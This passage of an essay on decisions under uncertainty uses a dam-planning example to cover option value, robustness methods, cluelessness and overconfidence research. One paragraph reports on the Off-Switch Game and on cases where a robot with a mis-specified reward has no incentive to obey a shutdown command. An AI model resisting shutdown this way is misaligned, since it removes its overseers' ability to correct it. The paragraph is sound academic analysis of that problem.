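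Real reports are less conclusive. Suppose the report is right 80% of the time, whichever plan is better, and the planner has to build now or never. At a credence of 0.57, an unfavourable report would lower her credence to about 0.25. Building is worthwhile only above 0.375, so she would not build the dam. Reading the report raises the value of her decision from 31.2 to about 40.4. At a credence of 0.95, an unfavourable report would lower her credence only to about 0.83. She would build anyway, so by her own estimate the report is worth nothing to her. It would need to be more than about 97% accurate to change her decision.

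This makes overconfidence hard to correct with information. If the planner is 95% confident but should be only 57% confident, the report is worth about 9.2, but she won't pay anything for it and won't act on it even if she gets it for free. Good's theorem doesn't require her to look at it, because the theorem guarantees a gain only when she thinks the evidence might change her decision.

The theorem holds only if the evidence is free, collecting it doesn't change what the plans are worth, and the planner expects to respond to it as Bayes' rule requires. A pilot with hypoxia can't assume that she will read another gauge correctly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that looking at it will help. The guarantee also applies only to the average over everything the evidence might show, so a planner can still reject a good dam because of a misleading report.

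### Wanting flexibility without knowing why

All these calculations require a list of what the planner might learn. She may also want to keep her options open because she doesn't know what will matter later to her or to the people who will drink the water. In 1979 the economist David Kreps asked what it would mean for a preference for keeping options open to be consistent.

Kreps studied choices between menus. A menu is a set of options from which a person will choose one later. On the usual view, a menu is worth exactly as much as the best thing on it, so a planner who prefers the dam to the smaller works should be indifferent between "dam" and "dam or smaller works". Kreps allowed her to prefer the longer menu. He imposed two main conditions. A longer menu is never worse, and if adding an option to a menu brings no benefit, adding it to an even longer menu brings none either. He proved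 that anyone who meets these conditions chooses *as if* she had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu like this:

value of menu = sum, over future tastes, of the best option on the menu given that taste

Suppose the region could come to care mostly about cheap water or mostly about the river. In the first case, the dam scores 10 and the smaller works score 4. In the second, the dam scores 2 and the smaller works score 8. Adding the scores from both cases, either plan alone is worth 12, and the menu with both is worth 18 because the region can choose the better plan in each case.

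Kreps derives the list of tastes from the person's choices, so she doesn't have to supply it herself. In a 1992 paper, he applied this to contingencies that people can't foresee. The eighteen-year-old choosing a profession can't say what she will care about at fifty, but she can still prefer a degree that leads to several careers. Likewise, a planner can be sure that the dam is best by today's standards and still have a reason not to commit the region for a century.

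Kreps's result shows only that a preference for flexibility is coherent. Someone who would pay a little for flexibility and someone who would pay a fortune can both satisfy his conditions, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them is right. The first condition, that having more options is never worse, fails for people who expect to be tempted. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he wanted fewer options when the Sirens began to sing.

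### Letting someone else stop the plan

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, makes a closely related argument about a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The plan has some value U to the human, which the robot doesn't know, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows U and stops the robot only when U is negative, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as much as either of the other choices. The robot gains by deferring only if it thinks U could be either positive or negative, and the gain can disappear if the human makes mistakes. A robot can also be certain for bad reasons. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, analyses how a robot's performance suffers when it has the wrong model of what the human cares about. Ryan Carey (2018)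 constructed cases in which designers' errors in specifying the possible reward functions leave the robot with no incentive to obey a shutdown command. Such a robot resembles the planner who ignores the report at 0.95, because it estimates the value of the human's decision using the mistaken beliefs that decision is supposed to correct.

### When waiting doesn't pay

In the dam example, waiting reveals the truth. If it revealed nothing, a planner with a credence of 0.57 would get 25.0 by building later and 31.2 by building now. The OECD chapter makes the same general point that delay gains nothing if it doesn't reduce the planner's ignorance. Partial learning may not be enough to justify waiting. If the new river records point to the better plan 80% of the time, waiting is worth about 32.4, barely more than building now. At 70%, it is worth only about 25.7. The records have to be at least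 78% reliable for this planner to gain by waiting.

Graham-Tomasi's proof also requires that some possible results favour development and others count against it. If the planner would build the dam regardless of what the river records showed, waiting for them would only delay construction.

Sometimes an owner can learn what she needs to know only by developing her land. Fisher and Krutilla assume instead that what she learns doesn't depend on whether she develops it. They think this is reasonable for wild species, because scientists discover their uses by studying them in a surviving habitat. In one of their examples, botanists found a perennial relative of corn in a Mexican mountain area that was slated for development. Fisher and Krutilla put the possible savings from a perennial crop at around $4 billion a year, though they call the figure highly conjectural. But an oil company that wants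 to know how much oil lies under a wilderness has to drill there. In such cases it can be best to develop part of an area to get the information, even if doing so turns out to be an irreversible mistake. A water planner might build one small reservoir first to find out how fast it fills with silt.

Delay can also close off the project. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that waiting often reduces the benefits of an action and sometimes removes the chance to act at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that housing will cover the dam site while the planner waits. Waiting is now worth 40p instead of 80p, and the threshold for building now falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so at a credence of 0.57 she should build. Neither building nor waiting keeps every option open, so the planner can't decide just by picking whichever looks more cautious.

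Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes two opposing reasons for caution in climate policy. A government may want to emit less now because it can't undo the damage that emissions may cause. It may also want to spend less on pollution control now because it can't recover the money if the equipment turns out to be unnecessary. The general idea of option value supports both, and only a quantitative model can show which is stronger. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, a related modelling study, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

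In some models, the prospect of learning more about global warming justifies smaller cuts in emissions now, although several economists had argued that it justified larger ones. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, replied that even the simplest model of warming doesn't meet the known conditions under which larger cuts follow. When they adapted an existing empirical model, they found that the prospect of better information justified smaller cuts for most parameter values. Governments might still need to make large cuts, because the result only compares a government that expects to learn with one that doesn't, and the damage from warming could justify large cuts in both cases.

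Those conditions come from Larry Epstein, who showed in 1980 that the 1974 argument is harder to extend when a planner chooses *how much* to build. Arrow, Fisher and Henry had covered all-or-nothing choices and projects whose benefits rise in proportion to their scale. In one of Epstein's models, a firm chooses its capital before it knows the price of its product, and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price can make the firm invest less or more at first, depending on how easily workers can replace machines and how output grows with scale. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the original conclusion holds more widely than these results suggest, provided one defines flexibility properly, and that the real exceptions are probably not important in practice. A planner choosing the height of a dam still can't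 assume that a lower one is more flexible.

Few studies have measured how large these option values are. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, in which quasi-option value justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. The chapter also describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. On average, the compensation they implicitly required for committing now, instead of waiting a year to learn more, was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The survey measures how much people want to wait rather than how much they would gain by waiting.

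Every calculation in this argument also requires the planner to assign a probability to the dam being the right choice. The OECD chapter suggests that waiting may help even when nobody knows the probabilities, because it may reveal them. That gives the planner a possible reason to wait, but no figure to weigh against the cost of the delay.

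## Choosing when no probabilities can be trusted

A plan is optimal if it has the highest expected value, which can't be calculated without probabilities. If the evidence doesn't justify any one set of probabilities, it isn't clear that any plan is optimal. Kunreuther, Heal and colleagues (2012), in *Risk Management and Climate Change*, think climate policy is in this position because studies rarely agree on the distribution of possible outcomes. A planner who feels certain about the best plan here may have assumed a set of probabilities without noticing.

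### Three plans in three futures

Suppose a region faces a wet, moderate or dry century. The planner can build one large dam (A), several dams in stages (B) or small works such as wells and pipe repairs (C). The payoffs below are invented. A plan's regret in a given future is the best payoff available in that future minus the plan's own payoff. In a dry century, A's payoff is −50 and the best plan, C, has a payoff of 60, so A's regret is 110.

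| Plan | Wet | Moderate | Dry | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one large dam | 100 | 20 | −50 | −50 | 110 |
| B, dams in stages | 80 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C, small works | 40 | 45 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

If the planner thinks a wet century is 80% likely and splits the remaining 20% equally between the other two cases, A has the highest expected value, at 77 against 74 for B. She should choose B if she wants to keep her largest possible regret as small as she can (the minimax regret rule), and C if she wants the highest worst-case payoff (the maximin rule).

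To see what certainty about A commits her to, let p be the probability of a wet century, with the rest still split equally.

A = 115p − 15

B = 30p + 50

C = 52.5 − 12.5p

A is best only if p is above 65/85, or about 0.76. B is best if p is between about 0.06 and 0.76, and C is best if p is lower than that. If hydrologists' estimates of p range from 0.5 to 0.9, the planner can't be sure that A is best unless she has a reason to trust the estimates above 0.76 over the lower ones.

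*What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) defines robustness as trading a small decrease in expected performance for a significant increase in performance in the worst cases. Plan B fits this definition well, because even at p = 0.8, choosing it over A lowers the expected value by only 3 and raises the worst payoff from −50 to 30.

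Minimax regret also leads to B, but its choice can depend on plans the planner would reject. Suppose an engineer proposes plan D, which would pay −100, 0 and 150. The planner rejects it because its largest regret is 200. But the best payoff in a dry century is now 150 instead of 60, which raises B's largest regret to 120 and C's to 90. By this rule, she should now switch from B to C, although she has learned nothing new about either.

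### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 if a red ball comes up than if a black one does. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

No single probability for black can explain both choices. Someone who prefers red to black seems to think black has less than a one-in-three chance. "Black or yellow" has a two-in-three chance, so someone who prefers it to "red or yellow" seems to think "red or yellow" is less likely. That would give black more than a one-in-three chance. The simplest explanation is that people prefer bets with known odds.

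These people may be making a mistake, or they may have no single probability for black, and the evidence may not call for one. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen follows earlier writers in representing such a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. For the urn, every function in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, while the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the set.

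Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, worked out a rule for choosing with such a set. The value of an option f is its lowest expected utility under any probability function P in the set:

value of f = min over P of E[u(f)]

A person following this rule picks the option with the highest value. For the urn, if utility is equal to money, the bet on red is worth $33 and the bet on black is worth $0, while "black or yellow" is worth $67 and "red or yellow" is worth $33. The person therefore picks red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second, as people commonly do.

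Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. One condition, uncertainty aversion, implies that someone who is indifferent between two bets will like a coin flip between them at least as much. For example, a person may be indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, but if a coin decides which colour she bets on, her chance of winning is exactly one in three, whatever the urn contains. Like Kreps's theorem about menus, the proof shows that a pattern of choice is coherent but doesn't settle how cautious to be, because it leaves open which probabilities belong in the set.

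Suppose the planner's set includes every p from 0.5 to 0.9. The lowest expected value is 42.5 for A, 65 for B and about 41 for C, so she should choose B. Maximin, which uses no probabilities, led to C.

Mogensen thinks requiring people to act as if the worst estimate were correct is too pessimistic. He considers a more permissive rule, maximality, which accepts an option unless some other option has a higher expected value on every probability function in the set. B has a higher expected value than C for every p from 0.5 to 0.9, so C is unacceptable. But A has a higher expected value than B at 0.9 and a lower one at 0.5, so the planner may choose either. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* treats the two rules as two notions of rationality. On that account, preferring B to C is objectively rational, because B has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. Preferring B to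 A is rational only in the subjective sense, because B's worst expected value is higher than A's.

The permissive rule has its own problem, which Mogensen takes from Elga. Suppose a person's probability for rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5. But each bet has a negative expected value for some probabilities in the range, so maximality permits the person to turn down the first and then the second, and miss the guaranteed $5.

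### Testing plans against many futures

These rules work only once someone has listed the plans and the possible futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, proposed a way to build those lists while analysing the problem. They ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests, instead of what the future will bring. The method, now called Robust Decision Making, works roughly like this for the water planner.

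1. With the people affected, she sets out what they want from a plan, what they could build, what they don't know, and which models connect these.
2. She simulates a few candidate plans, including her favourite, in hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future combines different assumptions about river flow, demand, silt and cost.
3. She looks for what the failures have in common. The large dam might fail mainly when the river loses over 15% of its flow *and* demand grows slowly.
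4. She changes the plans to deal with those weaknesses, or adds new ones, and runs the simulations again.
5. She compares the plans that remain, and asks how likely the bad futures would have to be for her to prefer a different one.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), a RAND brief, contrasts this with using models and data to describe a single best-estimate future. The planner can start without feeling any doubt. If the faulty-process claim is true of her, the third and fourth steps give her a chance to find what she left out, unless her models leave it out too.

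### Plans with triggers

The planner may also be able to decide now what would make her change course later. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) builds on the idea that a planner should commit to short-term actions and set up a framework to guide later ones. In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) describe how each action eventually reaches a tipping point where it no longer meets its objectives. They draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, on which a planner can change lines before the current one ends.

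Suppose small works can supply the region until yearly demand reaches 120 units, and a dam takes ten years to build. If demand never grows by more than 2 units a year, the planner has to start the dam by the time demand reaches 100. If it could grow by 3 units a year, she has to start by 90. She can set this threshold without predicting when demand will reach it, as long as she has an upper limit on how fast demand can grow.

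Writing the trigger down in advance also protects the plan from later overconfidence. In twenty years, an official who feels 95% sure might see no point in consulting new data, but a demand of 100 units would still start the review. Uncertain Futures, a website on planning methods, lists flood protection in the Dutch Delta Programme and flood planning in New Zealand among the approach's applications. According to *Using an adaptation pathways approach to explore the solution space* (Maven's Notebook, 2024), speakers at a seminar considered how the approach might help manage California's Delta.

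### How wrong an estimate can be

Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate could be before a plan stops being good enough. Suppose the planner's best estimate of p is 0.9 and she needs an expected value of at least 60. Plan A meets this requirement as long as p is above about 0.65, so it tolerates an error of 0.25. Plan B meets it down to 0.33, so it tolerates an error of 0.57. Plan C never meets it. B is therefore the most robust plan. If she needs 80 instead, only A meets the requirement, and it tolerates an error of 0.07.

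The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich is the theory's main critic. Sniedovich (2009) argues that the theory's measure of robustness is only local, because it starts at the estimate and moves outward until the first failure. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* adds that the robustness model is a simple case of the much older maximin rule, and is unsuitable for severe uncertainty because it is local.

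For example, suppose the best estimate of a river's flow is 100. Plan X works at flows from 80 to 120, and plan Y works at every flow except those between 115 and 120. Info-gap gives X a robustness of 20 and Y a robustness of 15, so X ranks higher. But if the true flow is 50, Y works and X doesn't. That possibility matters little to a planner who has good reason to think her estimate is roughly right. But the theory's supporters recommend it for cases where the estimate may be very poor, and in those cases it makes more sense to measure robustness across the whole range of flows.

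### The lake that may turn cloudy

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared optimal, robust and precautionary strategies in a computer model. A village beside a clear lake wants economic development, which will add phosphorus to the water. Above some critical concentration, which nobody knows, the lake suddenly turns cloudy. The rule for the amount of phosphorus is simple:

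next year = 0.2 × this year + natural inflow + the town's pollution (+ 0.25 if the lake is cloudy)

The natural inflow averages 0.1. The extra 0.25 is phosphorus that a cloudy lake recycles, and it can keep the lake cloudy permanently. If the critical level is 0.3, a cloudy lake settles at about 0.44 even if the town stops polluting. The town gains 1 for each unit of pollution it allows and loses 10 for each year the lake is cloudy.

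Lempert and Collins tried three definitions of robustness: giving up some optimal performance to depend less on assumptions, performing acceptably across a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. They concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough alternatives. They also thought robust methods captured the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its faults.

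*Lab 4* (2025), an exercise from the engineering course ENGS 199.20, rebuilt the model and published figures for two of the strategies. In it, scientists who have studied nearby lakes think the critical level is around 0.8. The bold strategy is optimal if their probabilities are right, and the cautious one starts with very little pollution and increases it slowly. The exercise ran 100 simulations of each strategy, each lasting 100 years, and discounted later years by 3% a year.

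| True critical level | Bold strategy | Cautious strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 |

The bold strategy gains about 8 if the lake is sturdy and loses about 293 if it is fragile. If those were the only two possibilities, the town should choose the bold strategy only if it is over 97% confident that the lake is sturdy (odds of more than about 37 to 1).

Under the bold strategy, the town still measures the lake every year and revises its estimate of the critical phosphorus level, but the measurements become precise only when phosphorus is already close to that level. In the fragile lake, the town cuts pollution sharply after the water has turned cloudy. A plan with triggers would fail in the same way if the warning came too late.

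The figures depend on some guesswork. The exercise's author could not fully reproduce the original results, corrected what seemed to be misprints in the paper, and read the cautious strategy's settings off a graph. However, a second study of a lake problem, *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, had a similar result. The strategy that maximised expected utility did much worse on its objectives once the researchers tested it under deep uncertainty.

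No simulation of this kind can show how likely the scientists are to be badly wrong. Lempert and Collins could calculate what happens to a town that trusts a mistaken assessment because they chose how mistaken it would be and how much harm a cloudy lake would do. To judge whether 97% confidence is reasonable, the town would have to look at how often such assessments have failed in real lakes.

### Probabilities hidden in the scenarios

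Critics of these methods say that choosing which futures to consider brings probabilities back in. Suppose someone adds a fourth, very dry future to the table of plans, in which A yields −50, B yields −20 and C yields 60. B's largest regret rises from 30 to 80, while C's stays at 60, so minimax regret now favours C. The result is the same whether the new future has a 20% chance or a one-in-a-million chance. The planner can only treat it as impossible, by leaving it out, or give it as much influence as any other future, by including it.

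Counting the futures in which a plan does well has a similar problem. The lake exercise used seven critical levels, from 0.3 to 0.9, and treated a regret of up to 12 as acceptable. The bold strategy's regret exceeded 12 only at the three levels below 0.6, so its success rate was four in seven. An analyst could raise that rate by testing more levels above 0.6, without learning anything about the lake. Anyone who treats the success rate as a reason to choose a plan is assuming that the tested levels are equally likely.

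Robust Decision Making deals with this partly by leaving probabilities until the last step. The planner can see that A needs p above 0.76 and argue about that figure openly, which is better than hiding it in a forecast. But she still has to decide which futures to simulate and whether 0.76 is plausible, using the same judgement she had reason to distrust.

### Paying not to know

Good's theorem about the value of free evidence assumes a single probability function. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give an example in which a person with a set of probability functions pays to avoid evidence.

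Two urns, X and Y, each contain ten marbles. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble will be drawn from. A person can take a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Since half of all the marbles are black, her probability for black is exactly 0.5, and the bet has an expected value of 1.

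Before she decides, someone offers to tell her which urn the coin picked. If she hears "X", the marble could come from an urn with no black marbles, with ten, or with any number in between. Her probability for black widens from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value now ranges from −1 to 3. If she judges options by their worst expected value, she will turn the bet down and get 0. The same happens if she hears "Y". She can foresee this, so she would pay anything less than 1 to avoid being told.

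If the planner follows the maxmin rule, she can therefore have a reason to sign the contract for the dam before new river data arrive, because the data would make her too unsure to act. Usually, the prospect of new data is a reason to wait. Bradley and Steele prefer the permissive rule, which sometimes allows people to pay to avoid evidence but never requires it. The person offered the bet could also make hearing the answer harmless by committing in advance to take the bet whichever urn she hears about, if she trusts herself to keep that commitment.

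### Cluelessness

The hardest case for the policy is one where the planner can't tell whether keeping her options open does any good. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), separates two kinds of ignorance about the distant effects of an action. Leaving home a minute early may change who meets whom and which children are born, but there is no reason to expect the changes to be good rather than bad. Greaves thinks it is reasonable to ignore such effects. In the second kind, which she calls complex cluelessness, there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

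Mogensen compares two charities. One grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. The other distributes bed nets against malaria, and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saves a young child's life for roughly $4,500. Saving children may also raise the future population or, if parents then choose to have fewer children, lower it. A larger population may bring more inventions or put more strain on the natural world. Mogensen argues that nearly all the difference in expected value between the two charities comes from effects over the very long run, where even a tiny change in the risk of human extinction would outweigh everything else. If the planner's set of probabilities includes at least one on which the wishes do more good, then under maximality she need not prefer the nets, even though they seem obviously better.

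Mogensen admits he can't prove that a rational person's probabilities must be so spread out, and he relies partly on intuition. He is even inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right. Greaves, quoted by Lewis (2023) in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, concedes that simply estimating each option's total value and choosing the highest may in the end be correct.

If Mogensen is right, the argument applies to caution too. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum post about the paper, asked why it would be good to save resources for later decision makers if we are clueless. The inequality behind option value assumes that whoever decides later will pick the better use. If the planner preserves a valley, her successors will probably know more than she does, but they may want worse things, and their choices will also have distant effects.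 Some probability assignments in a wide enough set will therefore favour building now.

*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* replies that people who were this clueless would have no reason even to learn, which is hard to accept because knowledge is useful for almost any goal. That counts against the widest sets of probabilities, but it doesn't show how narrow those sets should be. Others propose deciding by the effects one can assess and setting the rest aside. A water planner already does something like this, because her job is to supply a region for a century, and nobody expects her to work out how the dam will affect the rest of history.

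## Laboratory experiments on certainty and accuracy

Most of the hit rates in the planner's story so far are invented. Psychologists have measured real ones by asking people questions with known answers and how sure they are of each answer. They can collect a hundred judgements from one person in an hour. But the questions are mostly about topics like geography or causes of death, and little depends on the answers.

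### How often people are right when they are sure

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how often people are wrong when they feel certain. They asked questions such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Participants chose an answer and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. About a fifth of the answers that participants called absolutely certain were wrong.

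People may say "100%" when they only mean "very likely", so the researchers also asked for odds, which have no upper limit. Participants saw two causes of death, picked the one they thought killed more Americans, and stated the odds that they were right. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, reports that their accuracy roughly matched their odds up to about 3 to 1. At 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time, but they were right 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time.

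These results support the discount claim and count against the reversal claim, because the answers with the most extreme odds were still the most accurate. Taking such certainty at face value makes forecasts much worse. Someone who says 99% and is right 73% of the time has a Brier score of about 0.265, worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%.

The participants also seem to have meant what they said. When the researchers offered them a bet on the answers they had given odds of 50 to 1 or better, 39 of 42 were willing to take it. In a version with real money, 13 of 19 agreed to play. They were wrong on 12% of those answers, whereas odds of 50 to 1 imply about 2%, and the researchers did not collect their losses.

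In 1965 Stuart Oskamp studied how people's confidence changes as they learn more about a case. He gave 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, a young man's case history in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 questions about him. Each question had five options, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. The judges' average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%.

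A planner usually becomes surer of the dam as she works through the studies. Oskamp's result suggests that her growing confidence is poor evidence that the studies have improved her judgement. But all his judges read about the same man, who may have been unusually hard to predict, so the experiment can't show how often extra material fails to help. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015) write in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* that scholars of clinical judgement almost universally advise clinicians to temper their confidence.

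### Hard questions and easy questions

In another 1977 paper, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people tasks that were close to impossible. In one, participants judged whether a drawing was by a European or an Asian child. They were right 53% of the time and were 68% confident on average. In another, they predicted from stock charts whether prices would rise or fall. They were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and were 65% confident. The gap shrank on easier questions, and people were underconfident once accuracy passed about 80%, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

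Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found the same pattern when 41 students answered 105 two-choice general-knowledge questions. On the questions that a clear majority got right, the students' average confidence was about 3 points below their accuracy. On those with no clear majority, they were 65% confident and 53% accurate. On the 13 questions that most of them got wrong, they were 69% confident and 23% accurate. Across the three groups of questions, average accuracy varied by almost 60 points and average confidence by only about 13.

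So a planner can't correct her confidence by lowering every estimate by the same amount. A reduction that suits the stock charts would make her too doubtful about easy questions. She first has to know how hard the question is, and people seem to be bad at judging this. *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) reports that participants treated a variety of tasks as easier than they were, and that 80% of them were overconfident.

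### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008) argue in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that researchers have used "overconfidence" to mean three different things. A student who thinks he got five questions right when he got three has *overestimated* his performance. A student who thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her has *overplaced* herself. Someone who is too sure that her answer is accurate shows *overprecision*, whatever she thinks of her ability.

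These errors don't always go together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but also to believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy show that this pattern can arise without any bias if people shrink their estimates toward their prior expectations, the same kind of adjustment that corrects the optimizer's curse.

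Suppose a student expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, then gets 9 because the quiz is easy. She has a rough sense of how she did, which on average points to the right score. Because that sense is unreliable, she should shrink it towards 5. She knows even less about the other students, so her estimate of their scores should stay closer to 5. With weights of 0.75 and 0.5 (the right ones if the variances for quiz difficulty, individual performance and error in her impression are 2, 1 and 1), her estimates are:

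her own score = 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 = 8

other students' scores = 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7

She underestimates her score, and she thinks she beat the others even if they all got 9 too. If the quiz is hard and everyone gets 1, the same weights lead her to estimate 2 for herself and 3 for the others, so she overestimates her score and thinks she did worse than average.

A planner's certainty about the dam is closest to overprecision. It doesn't matter to the region whether she thinks she is better than other planners. The most popular kind of experiment asks people how likely they are to have answered a particular question correctly. On a single question, being too sure of the answer is the same as overestimating one's performance, so these experiments can't isolate overprecision.

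Researchers can measure overprecision more directly by asking people for a range, such as an interval they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. Moore and Healy report that such intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. Asking the question differently changes the size of the error but doesn't make the intervals too wide. Overprecision is the most persistent of the three kinds, and it is strong evidence for the discount claim because it doesn't depend on people having a high opinion of themselves.

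### Whether the questions were unfair

Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that much of the apparent overconfidence came from the choice of questions. They proposed that people answer by looking for a cue. Someone asked which of two cities is larger might remember that only one has a famous football team. She chooses that city, and her confidence is her estimate of how often this cue gives the right answer.

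Suppose the city with the team is the larger one in 80% of all such pairs, and she has learned this from experience, so she should be 80% confident. But an experimenter who wants an interesting quiz may choose many pairs in which the smaller city has the team. If the smaller city has it in 45 of the 100 pairs, she will be right 55% of the time and seem overconfident by 25 percentage points, although she has judged the cue's reliability correctly.

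To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues compared questions they had selected informally with questions drawn at random from a defined set. In *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, Koriat (2018) recounts that people got 53% of the informal questions right and 72% of the random ones. They were strongly overconfident on the informal set but not on the random set. Peter Juslin got a similar result in 1994, with accuracy of 63% on selected questions and 76% on random ones. Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson extended the criticism to the hard-easy effect in 2000.

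The random questions were also much easier, so the hard-easy effect alone might explain why overconfidence disappeared. Critics can answer that the random questions were easier *because* they were fair, since experimenters who choose questions informally tend to pick difficult or misleading ones. The two explanations are hard to separate because people's ordinary cues usually work badly on sets of questions they find hard.

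If the critics are right, people's certainty is reliable on questions like those they meet every day. That helps the planner only if her decision resembles those questions. Nobody commissions a study for obvious choices, such as whether to repair a burst pipe, so the ones she gets may be closer to an experimenter's tricky quiz than to a random sample of everyday questions. The cues she relies on also come mostly from smaller works and may not hold for large dams. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* notes that professionals who get regular feedback, such as weather forecasters, show little or no overconfidence.

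### Whether random error explains the pattern

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu raised a different objection in 1994, pointing out that random error in people's reports can look like overconfidence even if the reports are right on average.

Suppose the planner answers 300 questions. On 100 of them she has a 70% chance of being right, on another 100 an 80% chance, and on the rest a 90% chance. She reports this chance correctly half the time, ten points too high a quarter of the time, and ten points too low a quarter of the time. The researcher then groups her answers by the chance she reported.

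| Reported confidence | Number of answers | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 | 70% |
| 70% | 75 | 73% |
| 80% | 100 | 80% |
| 90% | 75 | 87% |
| 100% | 25 | 90% |

Her average report is 80% and she is right 80% of the time, yet she looks overconfident when she is certain and underconfident when she isn't. She happened to report too high a confidence on every answer she calls certain, just as the plan with the highest estimate is often one whose value she happened to overestimate.

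This explains why people would be less accurate than they claim at the top of the scale, but not why their average confidence would exceed their average accuracy. In the task with stock charts, the average gap was 18 points. Random error can produce part of such a gap, because someone guessing on a scale that starts at 50% can err only upwards. To reach an average of 65%, though, pure guessers would have to overstate their confidence by an average of 15 points. Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, also objects that people who make this argument seem to mean something quite different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists had set out to explain.

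The cause matters less to the planner than to the psychologists. Even if all her errors are random, she is right only 90% of the time when she says 100%, so the discount claim is true of her and she should say 90%. But in that case she should also say 70% when she feels 60% sure, and generally move every report towards her average instead of distrusting only her certainty. She could also reduce the error by judging the same question again on another day, without looking at her first answer, and averaging the two figures.

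### Questions that mislead most people

Gigerenzer and other critics wanted experimenters to use representative questions, meaning questions drawn at random from the world. Koriat argues that such questions can't show why confidence rises with accuracy. People know their surroundings fairly well, so the popular answer to these questions is usually the right one. People may be detecting the truth, or they may just be more confident of popular answers. To tell these apart, a researcher needs questions that most people get wrong.

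The idea came from a 1975 experiment in which Koriat had people match pairs of opposites in languages they didn't know, such as Yoruba, with their English translations. They were right 58% of the time, and more often right when they felt surer. It was unclear how they could tell which of their guesses were correct. When he repeated the task with many words that most people mistranslate, the people who gave the wrong translation were surer than those who gave the right one.

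Koriat collected 16 experiments that allowed this comparison, 11 from his own laboratory. The tasks included answering trivia questions, comparing the lengths of lines, remembering sentences and predicting other people's preferences. In all 16, people were more confident when right than when wrong on the ordinary questions, and the reverse was true on the misleading ones. *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* found the same pattern among both the more and the less knowledgeable students.

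He then gave 120 students a test that contained 62 questions of each type, with these results.

| | Questions most people got right | Questions most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.6% | 31.0% |
| Average confidence | 70.0% | 69.8% |
| Confidence of those who answered correctly | 71.7% | 66.6% |
| Confidence of those who answered wrongly | 64.9% | 70.8% |

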